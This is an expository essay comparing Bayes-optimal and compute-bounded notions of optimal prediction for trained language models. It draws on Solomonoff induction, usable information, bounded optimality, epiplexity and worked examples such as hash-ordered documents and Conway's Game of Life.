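# Bayes-optimal and compute-bounded prediction: which optimum do trained networks approach as they scale?

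## Two meanings of optimal prediction

Bayes-optimal prediction and compute-bounded prediction are two standards for judging a system that assigns probabilities to what comes next. The choice between them now matters in practice because of language models. A language model is a neural network that takes text and outputs a probability for every possible next token (a word or a piece of a word). Training adjusts the network's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, so that it gives more probability to the tokens that actually follow. Larger networks and more text have so far improved these predictions, but researchers disagree about what the predictions are approaching.

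"Optimal" can refer to the Bayes-optimal predictor, which outputs the true conditional probabilities given everything observed, however much computation that takes. It can also refer to a bounded optimum, the predictor with the best expected score among those that fit within a stated limit on compute. The two are the same on some data, but if standard cryptographic assumptions hold, they differ greatly on other data, and a claim about what huge networks will be able to do can be true of one optimum and false of the other.

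### Log loss and its minimum

Training scores a predictor by log loss, the average negative logarithm of the probability it gave to each token that came next. With base-2 logarithms, the loss is measured in bits, so a token given probability 1/2 has a loss of one bit and a token given probability 1/1024 has a loss of ten. These are the same bits used to measure file size. As *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (2026) explains, the negative log probability of an outcome is the length of its code when the predictor is used to compress data, so better prediction produces shorter files.

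Let p be the true distribution of the outcome x and q the predictor's. The expected loss is the sum over x of −p(x) log q(x). Adding and subtracting log p(x) inside the sum splits it in two:

expected loss = H(p) + KL(p‖q)

H(p), the entropy of the source, is the sum of −p(x) log p(x) and does not depend on the predictor q. KL(p‖q), the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the sum of p(x) log [p(x)/q(x)]. It is never negative, and it is zero only when q equals p. The lowest possible expected loss is therefore H(p), and only the true distribution attains it. For text, the same holds in every context that occurs with positive probability.

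A coin that lands heads 90% of the time has an entropy of 0.47 bits per toss. A predictor that always gives even odds has an average loss of 1 bit, of which 0.53 is divergence. A predictor that gives heads 99% has an average loss of 0.68 bits, mostly from the rare tails, to which it gives only 1%.

The same holds when the outcome is a whole document, because the log probability of a document is the sum of the log probabilities of its tokens. Cao and Vempala (2025), in *Provable Long-Range Benefits of Next-Token Prediction*, point out that predicting token by token and modelling whole documents are equivalent if one ignores computation, but stress that this fails when computation is taken into account.

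The decomposition identifies the minimiser over all functions, but it does not show whether a given network can represent that function or whether training can find it. *Foundation-Preserving Optimization in Generalized Eigenspace* (2026) therefore splits a model's divergence from the data into an optimisation error and the smallest divergence that its class of models allows.

### Known source or unknown source

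"Bayes-optimal" has two readings, and Cagnetta and Christensen (2026) work out both in one toy model in *In-Context Learning Before Specialisation*. In their model, a topic is a probability distribution over a vocabulary of K tokens. A list of topics is drawn at random and then stays fixed. To produce a document, the source picks one topic from the list and draws every token independently from that topic.

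Suppose the predictor knows the full list of topics but not which one produced the current document. Bayes' rule weights each topic in proportion to the probability that it would have produced the tokens so far, and the prediction is the weighted average of the topics' predictions. This is the true conditional distribution of a known source, so by the argument above no predictor can do better. The weight on wrong topics shrinks exponentially as the document goes on, and the number of tokens needed to identify the right topic grows only logarithmically with the number of topics.

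Now suppose the document comes from a new topic that is on no list, so prediction must rely on the tokens seen so far and the prior, the rule for drawing topics (here, uniformly over all distributions). Averaging over every possible topic, weighted by its posterior probability, gives a probability of (count of a so far + 1)/(t + K) that the next token is a, where t is the number of tokens seen and K is the vocabulary size. With a vocabulary of four letters and three a's among the first six letters, this probability is 4/10. This predictor has the lowest average loss over topics drawn from the prior, but on any particular topic it does worse than the topic's own distribution would. For long contexts, the average shortfall is about (K − 1)/(2t) nats.

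Cagnetta and Christensen then trained one-layer transformers (the transformer is the standard architecture for language models) on such documents. With 32 tokens in the vocabulary, 512 topics and documents 128 tokens long, the loss on listed topics and the loss on new topics at first fell together towards the unknown-source optimum as the training set grew. With still more documents, the loss on listed topics dropped further, to the known-source optimum, while the loss on new topics rose. The network approached Bayes-optimal prediction in both phases, but the optimum was different in each. Both optima take little computation in this model, so the agreement is not evidence about sources whose optimum takes a lot.

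In this model, a shortage of data also raises the loss, even when compute is unlimited. An ideal Bayesian learner still falls short of the known-source optimum because it has to infer the list of topics from the training documents. The leading term of its excess loss is the number of free parameters in the list divided by twice the number of training tokens.

"Unbounded optimum" is another name for the known-source predictor, the one that outputs the true conditional probabilities.

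### Uncomputable or merely expensive

Neither reading limits how much computation the predictor can use. Solomonoff induction takes the unknown-source reading to its extreme by averaging over every computable source. It is uncomputable, meaning that no program outputs its predictions exactly, however long it runs. Optimal predictions for a known source are usually computable, but computing them can take impractically long. If a source runs a known program on a random seed of 128 bits, a predictor can try all 2^128 seeds, discard those whose output disagrees with the text so far, and count what the remaining seeds produce next. This predictor is a short program that always finishes, but at a billion billion seeds per second it would take roughly ten trillion years.

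In *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) make the same distinction between two notions of randomness. A sequence can be random because no algorithm predicts it, or because no polynomial-time algorithm (one whose running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the input length) does. The objection that Bayes-optimal prediction is uncomputable therefore applies to Solomonoff's version but not to most concrete sources, for which the optimal prediction is computable but may be intractable.

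### The bounded optimum, and which bound

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, give a definition that covers every kind of budget. Choose a class V of permitted predictors. For an observation x and an outcome y, let

H_V(Y|X) = the infimum, over f in V, of the expected value of −log f[x](y)

where f[x](y) is the probability that f gives to y after observing x. In words, it is the lowest expected log loss that the class can get down to. (An infimum is a greatest lower bound; in some classes no single member attains it.) If V contains all functions, the value is the ordinary Shannon entropy. Taking predictors out of V can only raise the value or leave it alone.

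Under this definition, computation can create usable information, which Shannon's theory forbids. In Shannon's theory, an encrypted message carries the same information about the sender's plans as its plain text if the cipher can be undone with enough computation. But a class of predictors that can handle language and cannot decrypt gets almost no usable information from the encrypted message until someone decrypts it.

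Everything now depends on what goes into V, and writers on the subject have put in quite different things.

| Budget | Predictors in the class | What the budget leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | All networks of one architecture with a given number of weights | How much data and training it takes to find the best one |
| Running time | All programs that answer within a given number of steps | Whether any training method finds the program |
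| Depth | All networks with a given number of layers, hence of serial steps per token | The width of each layer |
| Training compute | All networks that a training run of a given number of arithmetic operations could produce | The split between network size and data |
| Reach of the optimiser | All networks that a particular training procedure arrives at | Only the random choices within a run |

"The bounded optimum" has no definite meaning without a stated budget, because the best members of these classes can be entirely different predictors. A wide, shallow network may have enough weights to store a long algorithm but too few layers to execute it. A short program may predict perfectly within the time limit even though no training run finds it, and Cao and Vempala raise the possibility that a good network exists but is intractable to find. The scoring rule can also differ. Finzi and colleagues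 limit running time, but their optimum minimises the loss on a dataset plus the length of the program in bits, so a short program can beat a slightly more accurate long one. In a footnote they allow for another class, the models that a given optimisation procedure reaches with a given architecture.

*Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), the paper that introduced the language model Chinchilla, sets an actual trained network beside two of these ideals. Write L for expected loss, f* for the Bayes-optimal predictor, f_N for the best transformer with N parameters, and g for the network that one pass of gradient steps over a finite dataset produces. Then

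L(g) = L(f*) + [L(f_N) − L(f*)] + [L(g) − L(f_N)]

The first term is the entropy of text. The first bracket is the extra loss from limited size, and the second is the extra loss from finite data and incomplete optimisation. The equation is an identity, so it holds for any network and is not evidence for one ideal over another. The sizes of the brackets are an empirical matter, and scaling laws (fitted curves of loss against size and data) provide evidence about them. In practice, no finite training run reaches f_N, because it has the best possible weights for the full distribution of text.

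### A document with a hash in it

A hash function thoroughly scrambles an input into a string of fixed length. SHA-256, a widely used one, outputs 256 bits. Suppose every document consists of a random 128-bit string and its SHA-256 hash, in one order or the other. The approximate loss per document, in bits, is as follows.

| Predictor | String first, then hash | Hash first, then string |
|---|---|---|
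| Bayes-optimal | 128 + 0 = 128 | 128 + 0 = 128 |
| Can compute the hash, cannot invert it | 128 + 0 = 128 | 256 + 128 = 384 |
| Cannot compute the hash | 128 + 256 = 384 | 256 + 128 = 384 |

The string determines the hash, so the document contains 128 bits of entropy in either order. When the hash comes first, the Bayes-optimal predictor achieves a total loss of 128 bits by hashing all 2^128 possible strings and keeping those whose hash matches the bits seen so far. Each new bit rules out about half of the candidates and adds about one bit of loss. After about 128 bits, only one candidate remains, so the rest of the hash and the whole string add almost no loss.

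A predictor that can run SHA-256 forwards but cannot search 2^128 inputs does equally well when the string comes first. It loses 128 bits on the string, then computes the hash and predicts it with certainty. When the hash comes first, it loses a full bit on each of the hash's 256 bits, because it has no efficient way to tell them from random bits, and then another 128 bits on the string, because it cannot recover the string from the hash. It can reduce this loss slightly near the end, for example by trying all 1,024 completions once only ten bits of the string are missing. A predictor that cannot compute the hash treats both parts as noise and loses 384 bits in either order.

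Ordinary text contains milder cases. Cao and Vempala give the example of the prompt "The prime factors of 49990139543 are". The writer can pick the primes first and multiply them, but a left-to-right predictor has to factor the number.

The figure of 384 depends on the unproven beliefs that no feasible computation can recover a random input from its SHA-256 hash or distinguish such a hash from random bits. Finzi and colleagues prove a related theorem by assuming that one-way permutations exist. A one-way permutation is a one-to-one scrambling of strings that is easy to compute but that no efficient algorithm can undo on more than a negligible share of inputs. Under this assumption, polynomial-time predictors do worse when the scrambled string comes first, by a margin that grows faster than the logarithm of the string's length. This guarantee is far weaker than a gap of 256 bits.

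If the beliefs hold, we cannot tell from the loss alone which optimum a network has reached. A network stuck at 384 bits on hash-first documents is almost exactly at the optimum for its running time but 256 bits above the unbounded optimum. An observer with similar resources could not distinguish those documents from 384 random bits.

### Regret, selection theorems and coherence

A selection theorem shows that any system that performs well enough in a class of environments must have a certain structure, such as an internal model of its surroundings. The term comes from *Selection Theorems* (johnswentworth, 2021), which proposes a research programme for understanding agents. These theorems are appealing because we could use them to learn something about a system's internals from its performance alone.

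"Well enough" usually means with low regret, where regret is how far an agent's performance falls short of the best possible. In the selection theorems about world models, "best possible" means the best with no compute limit. For log loss, this regret equals the divergence term KL(p‖q). On hash-first documents, the best feasible predictor has a regret of about 256 bits against the unbounded optimum and zero against the best predictor in its own class. A theorem that assumes low regret against the unbounded optimum therefore doesn't apply to this predictor on those documents.

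An agent is coherent if it accepts no combination of bets or trades that guarantees a loss. Someone who pays 60 cents for a ticket worth a dollar if it rains, and 60 cents for one worth a dollar if it doesn't, loses 20 cents either way. Strict coherence can also require unlimited computation. For example, an agent that can see the 128-bit string but still offers even odds on each bit of the hash will lose every bet to anyone who runs SHA-256.

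Results about trained networks often assume that one component reaches the unbounded optimum. *Task Ecologies and the Evolution of World-Tracking Representations in Large Language Models* (2026) pairs each internal representation with a Bayes-optimal decoder, the part that turns a representation into predictions. Its theorem does not cover gradient descent on a transformer's weights, and the paper leaves open how far a real transformer's decoder falls short of that optimum.

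### Three views

On one view, Bayes-optimal prediction is the limit that matters, because it alone minimises the loss and scale keeps removing obstacles to it. On a second view, the relevant limit is the best predictor possible within a compute budget. *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* makes the general case for this view, proposing that artificial intelligence is usefully characterised as the study of bounded optimality. On a third view, neither optimum is the relevant limit, because gradient descent finds only some of the predictors that a network could represent, and those it finds set the limit.

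The disagreement is partly about how much of the training text resembles the hash example, which computations a fixed number of layers rules out, and how many of those a model can recover by writing out intermediate steps. It is also about whether we can tell from measured loss curves how far a network is from either optimum, whether the theorems about world models and coherence still hold when their premises refer to a bounded optimum, and whether experimenters find the predicted structures inside trained networks.

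## The view that Bayes-optimal prediction is the limit that matters

The true conditional distribution is the only minimiser of log loss. More capacity lets a network represent functions closer to it, and more data provides more evidence about it, so both tend to lower the loss. People who treat this unbounded optimum as the relevant limit claim that it shows the direction in which training pushes a network, and therefore which skills will still lower the loss once the network has learned the easy ones. They can hold this view without believing that any network will reach the optimum.

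### Predicting a text can be harder than writing it

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the risks of AI, used this reasoning in 2023 to argue against the belief that a network trained on human text cannot become more capable than the people who wrote it. He pointed to lists of products of two primes, each followed by its factors, and lists of hashes, each followed by its plaintext. Like the factoring prompt and the hash-first documents above, these lists are easy to write and hard to predict.

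Some of his examples don't involve number theory. The results section of a scientific paper depends on what happened in the experiment, so predicting it well takes knowledge of the world as well as of how scientists write. A predictor also has to work out which mistake a particular person is about to make, something the person doesn't need to do.

Yudkowsky grants that a language model won't factor large products, but his argument still establishes that matching the writer's skill does not minimize the loss. Partial progress can also lower it. For example, if a product ends in 3 and its first listed factor ends in 7, the second must end in 9. A predictor that uses only the rule for multiplying last digits saves about two bits over guessing among 1, 3, 7 and 9. One that can divide saves all the bits for the second factor, and one that can factor also saves nearly all the bits for the first.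 The argument doesn't show that a feasible network contains the better predictor or that training would find it, and it gives no estimate of where the real limit is.

The pseudonymous writer janus calls language models simulators because repeatedly sampling a token from the prediction and appending it to the text produces a simulation of whatever the text describes. In janus's account, the training objective is Bayes-optimal conditional inference with the training distribution as the prior. Given a prompt, the ideal prediction assigns each continuation the probability that the processes behind the training text would produce it. This describes the predictor that minimises the training loss, which is the same whatever the network's size and however far the network is from that minimum.

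### How training produces Bayesian predictions

A separate argument explains why ordinary training would push a network towards Bayesian inference that nobody programmed. Ortega, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Meta-learning of Sequential Strategies*, consider a network that trains on sequences from many sources. A random draw picks a source θ with probability P(θ), and the source produces a sequence τ. If π(τ) is the probability that the network gives to the sequence, then

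expected loss = −Σ_θ P(θ) Σ_τ P(τ|θ) log π(τ) = −Σ_τ P(τ) log π(τ)

where P(τ) = Σ_θ P(θ)P(τ|θ) is the mixture of all the sources. The right-hand side is the log loss against a single distribution, so the mixture is its only minimiser. Conditioned on the tokens so far, the mixture makes the same kind of posterior-weighted prediction as the known-source predictor in the topic model above.

A network can make Bayesian predictions without applying Bayes' rule, because the frequencies in its training data already match those predictions. Suppose half the training sequences come from a fair coin and half from a coin that lands heads 90% of the time. Among sequences that begin with three heads, about 85% come from the biased coin, and the next toss is heads about 84% of the time. A network that matches this frequency makes the Bayesian prediction, even though the sequences aren't labeled by coin.

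Experiments support the argument on tasks where the Bayes-optimal agent can be computed. In *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents*, Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues (2020) compared trained agents with Bayes-optimal ones on prediction tasks and on bandit tasks, in which an agent repeatedly chooses among options with unknown payoffs. The trained and Bayes-optimal agents behaved alike, and their computational structures were similar enough that one could approximately simulate the other. Mikulik and colleagues also found that Bayes-optimal agents are fixed points of the training dynamics, so an agent that becomes Bayes-optimal stays that way under further training. They suggest that meta-training might approximate Bayes-optimal agents even on tasks for which no tractable model exists. This is an extrapolation, since those tasks don't allow a direct comparison.

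The argument also assumes that the true source is one of the sources used in training, and its guarantee covers only the situations that training samples. In the experiments in *Memory-Based Meta-Learning on Non-Stationary Distributions* (2023), every model performed worse on sequences longer than those in training. An exact Bayesian calculation would not depend on training length.

### Solomonoff induction

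Ortega and colleagues leave the choice of prior open. Solomonoff induction fills it in with every computable source. It weights each source μ in proportion to 2^−K(μ), where K(μ), the Kolmogorov complexity of μ, is the length in bits of the shortest program that generates it on a fixed universal machine (an idealised computer that can run any program). A source with a 10-bit program gets 1,024 times the weight of one with a 20-bit program. The predictor is the mixture

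M(x) = Σ_μ w_μ μ(x), with w_μ proportional to 2^−K(μ)

As Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction*, explains, the guarantee for such mixtures follows from one inequality. The sum includes the true source, so M(x) is at least w_μ μ(x) for every sequence x. Taking logarithms, the mixture's total log loss exceeds the true source's by at most −log w_μ, which is K(μ) plus a constant, however long the sequence. A standard inequality between divergence and squared error then gives the bound that Wan and Mei (2025), in *Large Language Models as Computable Approximations to Solomonoff Induction*, quote for sequences of bits:

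Σ_t E[(M(0|x_1…x_t) − μ(0|x_1…x_t))²] ≤ (ln 2 / 2) K(μ) + c

The left side sums the expected squared errors over an infinite sequence, and the right side is finite. If the source has a 1,000-bit program, the total is at most about 347, ignoring c. On average, the probabilities are therefore off by 0.1 or more at most about 35,000 times, and after that the predictor is nearly as good as one that knew the source from the start.

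No program can deliver this guarantee. Suppose a program p made predictions that converged to the truth on every computable sequence. We can build a sequence by running p at each step and choosing a bit to which it gives a probability of at most one half. The sequence is computable because p is, yet p's loss is at least one bit on every token. Sterkenburg traces this argument to the philosopher Hilary Putnam. Running more programs for longer can approximate Solomonoff's predictions, but Sterkenburg gives a proof that the approximations needn't improve at every stage. Someone who stops the calculation has no general way of knowing how close the result is to Solomonoff's predictions.

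### Powerful predictors must be complex

In *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?*, Legg (2006) asks what computable predictors can achieve if they are not required to learn every computable sequence. He allows them unlimited time and data, and counts a sequence as learned if the predictor eventually stops making mistakes on it.

For any predictor p, a program that outputs the opposite of whatever p predicts is only a few lines longer than p, so every predictor fails on some sequence barely more complex than itself. A predictor that can learn all sequences of complexity up to n must therefore have a complexity of at least about n. Legg also shows that a complexity of n plus a term of order log n is enough. His predictor runs all programs of up to n bits in parallel and follows one that matches the data, but the number of those programs that produce infinite output must be built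 into it.

Legg's incompleteness result limits our ability to recognise such predictors. Suppose a program searches all the proofs in a consistent system of mathematical axioms for one showing that some predictor learns every sequence of complexity up to n. The program needs only about log n bits to specify n. If it found such a proof, it would be a short description of a predictor that must have complexity of about n, which is impossible for large n. Beyond some threshold for n, which Legg puts in the order of 1,000 for reasonable choices, such predictors exist but the system cannot prove that any particular one learns all these sequences.

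The bound on complexity is loose for a large network. A trillion 16-bit weights can hold a 16-trillion-bit program, so the theorem allows such a network to learn very complex sequences. Computation time is the more serious constraint. Legg shows that a single short predictor learns every sequence for which some program can produce the first n symbols in fewer than 2^n steps once n is large enough. That covers any source with a practical running time. But the predictor runs every program of up to n bits for 2^(n+1) steps, so one prediction at n = 100 takes about 2^202 steps.

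### Language models as approximations to the ideal

Wan and Mei claim that language-model training approximates Solomonoff's prior. For any text x, they build a program from the trained model, a compressed code for x that the model can decode, and a random seed for generating a continuation. Summing 2^−(program length) over all seeds gives a lower bound on M(x), the probability that Solomonoff's prior assigns to x. As training lowers the loss, the code gets shorter and the sum rises. They conclude that adding parameters makes the approximation more precise.

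But a lower bound can rise and still level off far below M(x). Zenil, Uthamacumaran and Ozelim (2026) make this objection in *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* and note that Wan and Mei's later formulation assumes the bound is close to M(x). Sterkenburg objects more generally that any computable predictor counts as an approximation to Solomonoff induction under some choice of universal machine and finite limits, so describing a predictor this way rules nothing out. Wan and Mei use some of this freedom when they build the trained weights into the machine, so that the weights' length no longer counts.

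Zenil and colleagues also tested 26 trained language models as predictors of digit sequences. They compared the models with a mixture over 177,591 simple programs that also gives 10% of its weight to a code based on symbol counts. By the inequality above, this mixture can never do worse than the counting code by more than log₂ 10, or 3.32 bits. After 24 symbols, every language model exceeded that limit on its worst sequence, trailing the counting code by between 4.5 bits for the best model and 128 for the worst. This is weak evidence about how Bayesian the models are on ordinary text, because they had not trained on this class of programs and a mixture that gave the counting code less weight could also exceed the limit. Larger models looked more like the program mixture in one family but less like it in another, and putting spaces between the digits removed much of the first trend. Zenil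 and colleagues conclude that they have not established an effect of scale in either direction.

### From a direction to an endpoint

The weak step in the case for the unbounded optimum is the inference from "X has a lower loss" to "scaling approaches X". Consider a source that alternates 0, 1, 0, 1 forever, and a class of predictors that have no access to earlier symbols. The unbounded optimum has zero loss. The best member of the class gives each symbol probability 1/2 and has a loss of one bit per token. Training moves towards that member and stops there, although a predictor that alternated would have a lower loss. Zenil and colleagues make the general point that minimising log loss over a limited class selects the member with the smallest divergence from the data, and that more computation on the same problem only approximates that member more closely.

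A network whose loss is very close to the minimum can still predict particular sources badly. Li and Teng (2026), in *Approximate Solomonoff Induction*, consider a predictor whose total expected log loss over a whole sequence is within η bits of the Bayesian mixture's. Averaged over sources drawn from the prior, its extra squared error is at most of order η. On a single source μ with prior weight w, the extra error can be of order η/w, which for Solomonoff's prior means η·2^K(μ).

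Li and Teng's construction takes an opening that the mixture gives probability q and replaces the predictor's next N predictions after it with coin flips. This adds at most qN bits to the expected loss, because the opening is so rare. With q = 2^−30 and an allowance of η = 0.01 bits, the predictor can guess at random for about ten million symbols. Yudkowsky's lists of prime factors are probably a small part of the training text, so a low average loss is weak evidence that a model predicts them well. Li and Teng also prove that the guarantee weakens only gradually if no source becomes more than C times as common at test time as in training. Adding rare kinds of problem to the training data therefore protects performance on them.

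### The growing budget

The best reply for this view is that the limits on real networks keep loosening, while each example of a limited class holds its limit fixed. Letting a predictor see one earlier symbol, for example, is enough for it to solve the alternating sequence. *Learning Universal Predictors* (2024) turns this idea into a training method by using universal machines to generate the training sequences. Li and Teng describe starting with short programs and short running times, then allowing longer ones while enlarging the network and the dataset. If optimisation remains effective as these grow, each stage gets closer to universal prediction, and any particular bound is temporary.

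The reply works only if a larger budget relaxes the limit that causes the loss. If predictors cannot see earlier symbols, letting them store probabilities to more decimal places keeps enlarging the class, but none of them will ever lose less than one bit per token on the alternating sequence. Neth (2022), in *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction*, also points out that computable approximations to Solomonoff prediction do not always converge with one another, but defenders of Solomonoff prediction rely on convergence to answer the objection that its prior depends on an arbitrary choice of machine.

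How much compute the remaining problems require also matters. If the only way to predict a text is to search 2^n possibilities, a millionfold increase in compute raises the largest feasible n by about 20. A growing compute budget can therefore become large enough for any given text of this kind, while the gap to the unbounded optimum stays large on data that keeps supplying texts with larger n.

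## The view that the best predictor under a compute budget is the limit

Every real predictor has a finite compute budget, even as budgets grow, and for any budget some program predicts best within it. On the second view, that program is the relevant limit. Stuart Russell and Devika Subramanian defined it exactly in their 1995 paper *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*. The paper is about agents that act, but it also covers prediction, since a predictor is an agent whose only action is to output probabilities and whose utility is minus its log loss.

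### Optimal programs instead of optimal actions

The definition starts from a machine M, the set L_M of programs that M can run, and a set E of environments with a probability for each. V(l, M, E) is the expected utility of running program l on M while the environment keeps changing. The bounded-optimal program is

l_opt = the program l in L_M that maximises V(l, M, E)

Perfect rationality, the classical standard, selects the best of all functions from observations to actions, whether or not the machine can compute it. In tournament chess, the perfectly rational player makes the best move before the clock runs out. No program on a personal computer can do that, because searching every line of play to the end would take far longer than the clock allows. A program can meet the standard of having the best expected tournament score among all programs the machine can hold. A computer with 8 megabytes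 of memory can hold at most 2^67,108,864 different programs, and because that number is finite, at least one of them has the best score, though nobody knows which.

An agent could instead optimise its thinking one decision at a time, choosing the line of thought that leads to the best result for the time it takes. Russell and Subramanian reject this standard because making that choice also takes computation time and is often harder than the original decision. In their approach, the designer does the optimisation by choosing one program for all the situations the agent may meet.

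Suppose a machine has three decision rules. The fast rule takes 2 seconds and has an expected reward of 0.2, the middle rule takes 5 seconds and has an expected reward of 0.5, and the slow rule takes 7 seconds and has an expected reward of 0.7. A deadline arrives at a random moment in the first 10 seconds, and the machine then acts on the best rule it has finished. Running only the slow rule gives an average reward of 0.21, because it finishes in time with probability 0.3. Running only the middle rule gives 0.25, because it finishes in time with probability 0.5, and no sequence of rules does better. An optimal program for this machine therefore never finishes its most accurate rule. In a simulated mail sorter, a well-chosen sequence of neural networks did about 7% better than the best single network on the same hardware.

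Exact bounded optimality is fragile, since a slightly faster machine can have a different best program. Russell and Subramanian therefore also define an asymptotic version. A program l is asymptotically bounded-optimal if there are constants k and n₀ such that, for every rival program l′ and every environment complexity n above n₀,

V*(l, kM, n, E) ≥ V*(l′, M, n, E)

Here V* is the worst-case value over environments of complexity n, and kM is the machine M made k times faster. l needs only a constant-factor speed-up to match any rival. For example, a program can handle an unknown deadline by running in turn the best programs for deadlines of 1, 2, 4 and 8 seconds, and so on. On a machine four times as fast, it does at least as well as a program built for the actual deadline.

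Sanmay Das, who thinks bounded optimality is the right goal for agent design, points out two open problems. The definition needs a distribution of expected problems, and finding the best program is usually intractable even when that distribution is known. For language models, the training text supplies the distribution, but finding the best program remains a problem. Russell and Subramanian prove that a learned program can come close to l_opt, but they assume a learning algorithm that gets close to the best rule of each running time. The third view differs on whether gradient descent does anything similar.

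### Boundedness and the difficulty of prediction

In *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, Yudkowsky (2023) concluded that GPTs are trained on a task harder than being human, and that it would therefore be surprising if they ended up thinking as humans do. Jan Kulveit replied the next day in a comment on the Effective Altruism Forum copy of the post.

Kulveit agreed that human ability is not a ceiling for predicting internet text. But he argued that human brains also minimise error in predicting their sensory input. With unlimited resources, that task is about as hard as predicting text, because it includes predicting anything a person might observe, such as data from a particle collider. Comparing a human's actual abilities with the hardest version of GPT's task therefore compares a bounded system with an unbounded problem. Kulveit saw the real differences between humans and GPTs in their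 data, architecture and limits. He called boundedness the central concept, since both have to decide where limited computation reduces prediction error most.

Yudkowsky gives the example of a mind that hears someone make up nonsense words and assigns 20% probability to the next one. Kulveit thought that a bounded predictor would devote little capacity to obviously random text. He made a similar point about human mistakes. Running the same faulty process that produced a systematic mistake may be the way to predict it with the least computation, while predicting a random slip would take far more computation than the gain in accuracy would justify. Limits on computation could therefore make a network think more like a human in some ways and less like one in others.

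In the same thread, Paul Christiano, another AI safety researcher, gave the analogy of a rock paper scissors game in which you see your opponent's move in advance, but encrypted. Perfect play requires breaking the encryption. If a trained player wins 33% of its games, we can infer almost nothing about that player from the difficulty of perfect play.

A defender on the LessWrong copy of *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* answered that the post is about whether the loss still rewards improvement once a network reaches human ability, not about the minimum of the loss, and that the example of the primes shows it does. The critic accepted this and disputed only the step that compares the difficulty of the two tasks. They still disagree about how much can be inferred from the unbounded optimum about a network that will never get near it, and settling that requires some account of what a limited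 predictor does instead.

### Epiplexity and time-bounded entropy

Finzi and colleagues offer such an account. They consider programs that assign probabilities to strings of n bits under a time limit T(n). A program P qualifies if it can output the probability of any given string within T(n) steps, and can also turn random bits into a sample from the same distribution within T(n) steps. Among all qualifying programs, let P* be the one that minimises

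|P| + E[log₂ 1/P(X)]

where |P| is the program's length in bits and X is the data. The first term is the cost of describing the model. The second is the expected log loss, which is the cost of describing the data with the model's help. The two parts of the minimum get separate names:

S_T(X) = |P*|, the epiplexity

H_T(X) = E[log₂ 1/P*(X)], the time-bounded entropy

Epiplexity is short for "epistemic complexity" and measures the structure that an observer with time limit T can extract from the data. Time-bounded entropy measures what still looks random to that observer. Uniformly random bits have high entropy and almost no epiplexity, because a very short program describes them as well as possible. A string that alternates between 0 and 1 has little of either. The output of a pseudorandom generator looks like random bits to any polynomial-time observer, so it too has almost no epiplexity.

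In machine learning, X is the whole dataset, so the program's length counts once however many examples there are. If an extra million bits of program lower the loss by 0.01 bits per token, they save more bits than they add once the dataset has more than 100 million tokens. The best program therefore depends on the amount of data as well as on the time limit.

The quantity H_V of Xu and colleagues is the lowest expected loss in a class of predictors. Their usable information is how much this loss falls when the predictor can see the input. Neither quantity includes the length of the predictor. Finzi and colleagues also object that a limit on prediction time leaves out the time needed to find the predictor, so the best member of the class may be a network that would take infinite data or compute to train. In their own scheme, a program that uses trained weights must either store them, which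 adds to its length, or recompute them by running the training, which counts toward the time limit. This only partly solves the problem, because P* is a minimum over all programs, including short, fast ones that nobody could ever find.

### How a limit can add structure

Finzi and colleagues use Conway's Game of Life to argue that a bounded predictor need not be a less detailed version of the unbounded one. The game runs on a grid of cells that are each alive or dead. At every step, a live cell survives if it has two or three live neighbours, and a dead cell comes alive if it has exactly three. All other cells are dead at the next step.

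The task is to predict the grid in Conway's Game of Life after k steps from its starting state. An observer with enough time can apply the rule k times, which takes a program a few lines long and gives zero loss. An observer without enough time has to find shortcuts. For example, a glider is a pattern of five live cells that reappears one cell further along the diagonal every four steps. An observer that recognises a glider can place it 100 cells away after 400 steps without computing the steps in between, provided nothing gets in its way. To predict well, this observer also needs to know about still blocks, oscillators and guns (patterns that keep producing gliders), and what happens when these collide, none of which is written in the rule.

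The bounded observer therefore has both a longer program and a higher loss than the unbounded one. A defender of the unbounded optimum can fairly reply that the bounded observer's predictions still approximate the true ones, because if we ignore program length, the best predictor in a limited class is the one with the smallest divergence from the truth. The Game of Life argument shows that two predictors can approximate the same probabilities with very different programs.

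Finzi and colleagues define emergence by comparing two observers, one with much less time than the other. A system shows emergence if both observers find the same amount of structure in a single step, up to a constant, but the observer with less time finds more structure over many steps, by a margin that grows without bound as the system gets larger. They haven't proved that the Game of Life meets this definition, and they expect a proof to be difficult because small changes to the rule can destroy the behaviour. More generally, they can prove only modest results about the amount of structure. If one-way functions exist, some data have epiplexity that grows at least as fast as the logarithm of their length, but this lower bound is far below the power-law growth they estimate for natural data.

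### Estimating epiplexity from loss curves

Nobody can search all programs for P*, so the estimates come from neural networks. Finzi and colleagues measure how many bits it takes to describe the training run that produced the network. Counting the network's weights would greatly overstate what it has learned, since many weights may carry little information.

In the simpler method, called prequential coding, the network predicts each new batch of data before training on it. The sum of these losses is the length of a code for both the data and the final network, because a receiver can repeat the same training while decoding. Subtracting the cost of encoding the same data with the final network leaves an estimate for the network alone:

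|P| ≈ Σ_i [loss on batch i when it first appeared − loss of the final network on batch i]

This is the area between the loss curve and the final loss. If the loss averages 0.5 bits per token above its final value over ten million tokens, the estimate is five million bits. The area is zero on pure noise, because the loss never falls, and small on very simple data, because the loss falls almost at once.

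If the excess loss after t tokens follows a power law, (t/D₀)^−β with β below 1, we can calculate the area for a run of D tokens:

∫₀^D [(t/D₀)^−β − (D/D₀)^−β] dt = (β/(1−β)) D₀^β D^(1−β)

Finzi and colleagues derive this expression by fixing the dataset at D tokens and taking the limit of their estimate as compute grows. With β = 0.3, doubling the dataset multiplies the estimated structure by about 1.6. The amount of data limits how much structure a network can extract, even with unlimited compute.

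The prequential estimate isn't rigorous, because it subtracts one upper bound from another, which doesn't give an upper bound, and because the argument behind it doesn't guarantee a program that runs within the time limit. A second method, requential coding, avoids both problems. A student network trains on tokens sampled from a teacher network, and each sampled token is encoded in roughly KL(teacher‖student) bits. Together, these bits form an explicit code for the student with a known running time, but computing it takes 2 to 10 times as long as computing the prequential estimate. The prequential estimate is typically several times larger than the requential one. The two methods rank similar datasets in much the same order, though this isn't guaranteed.

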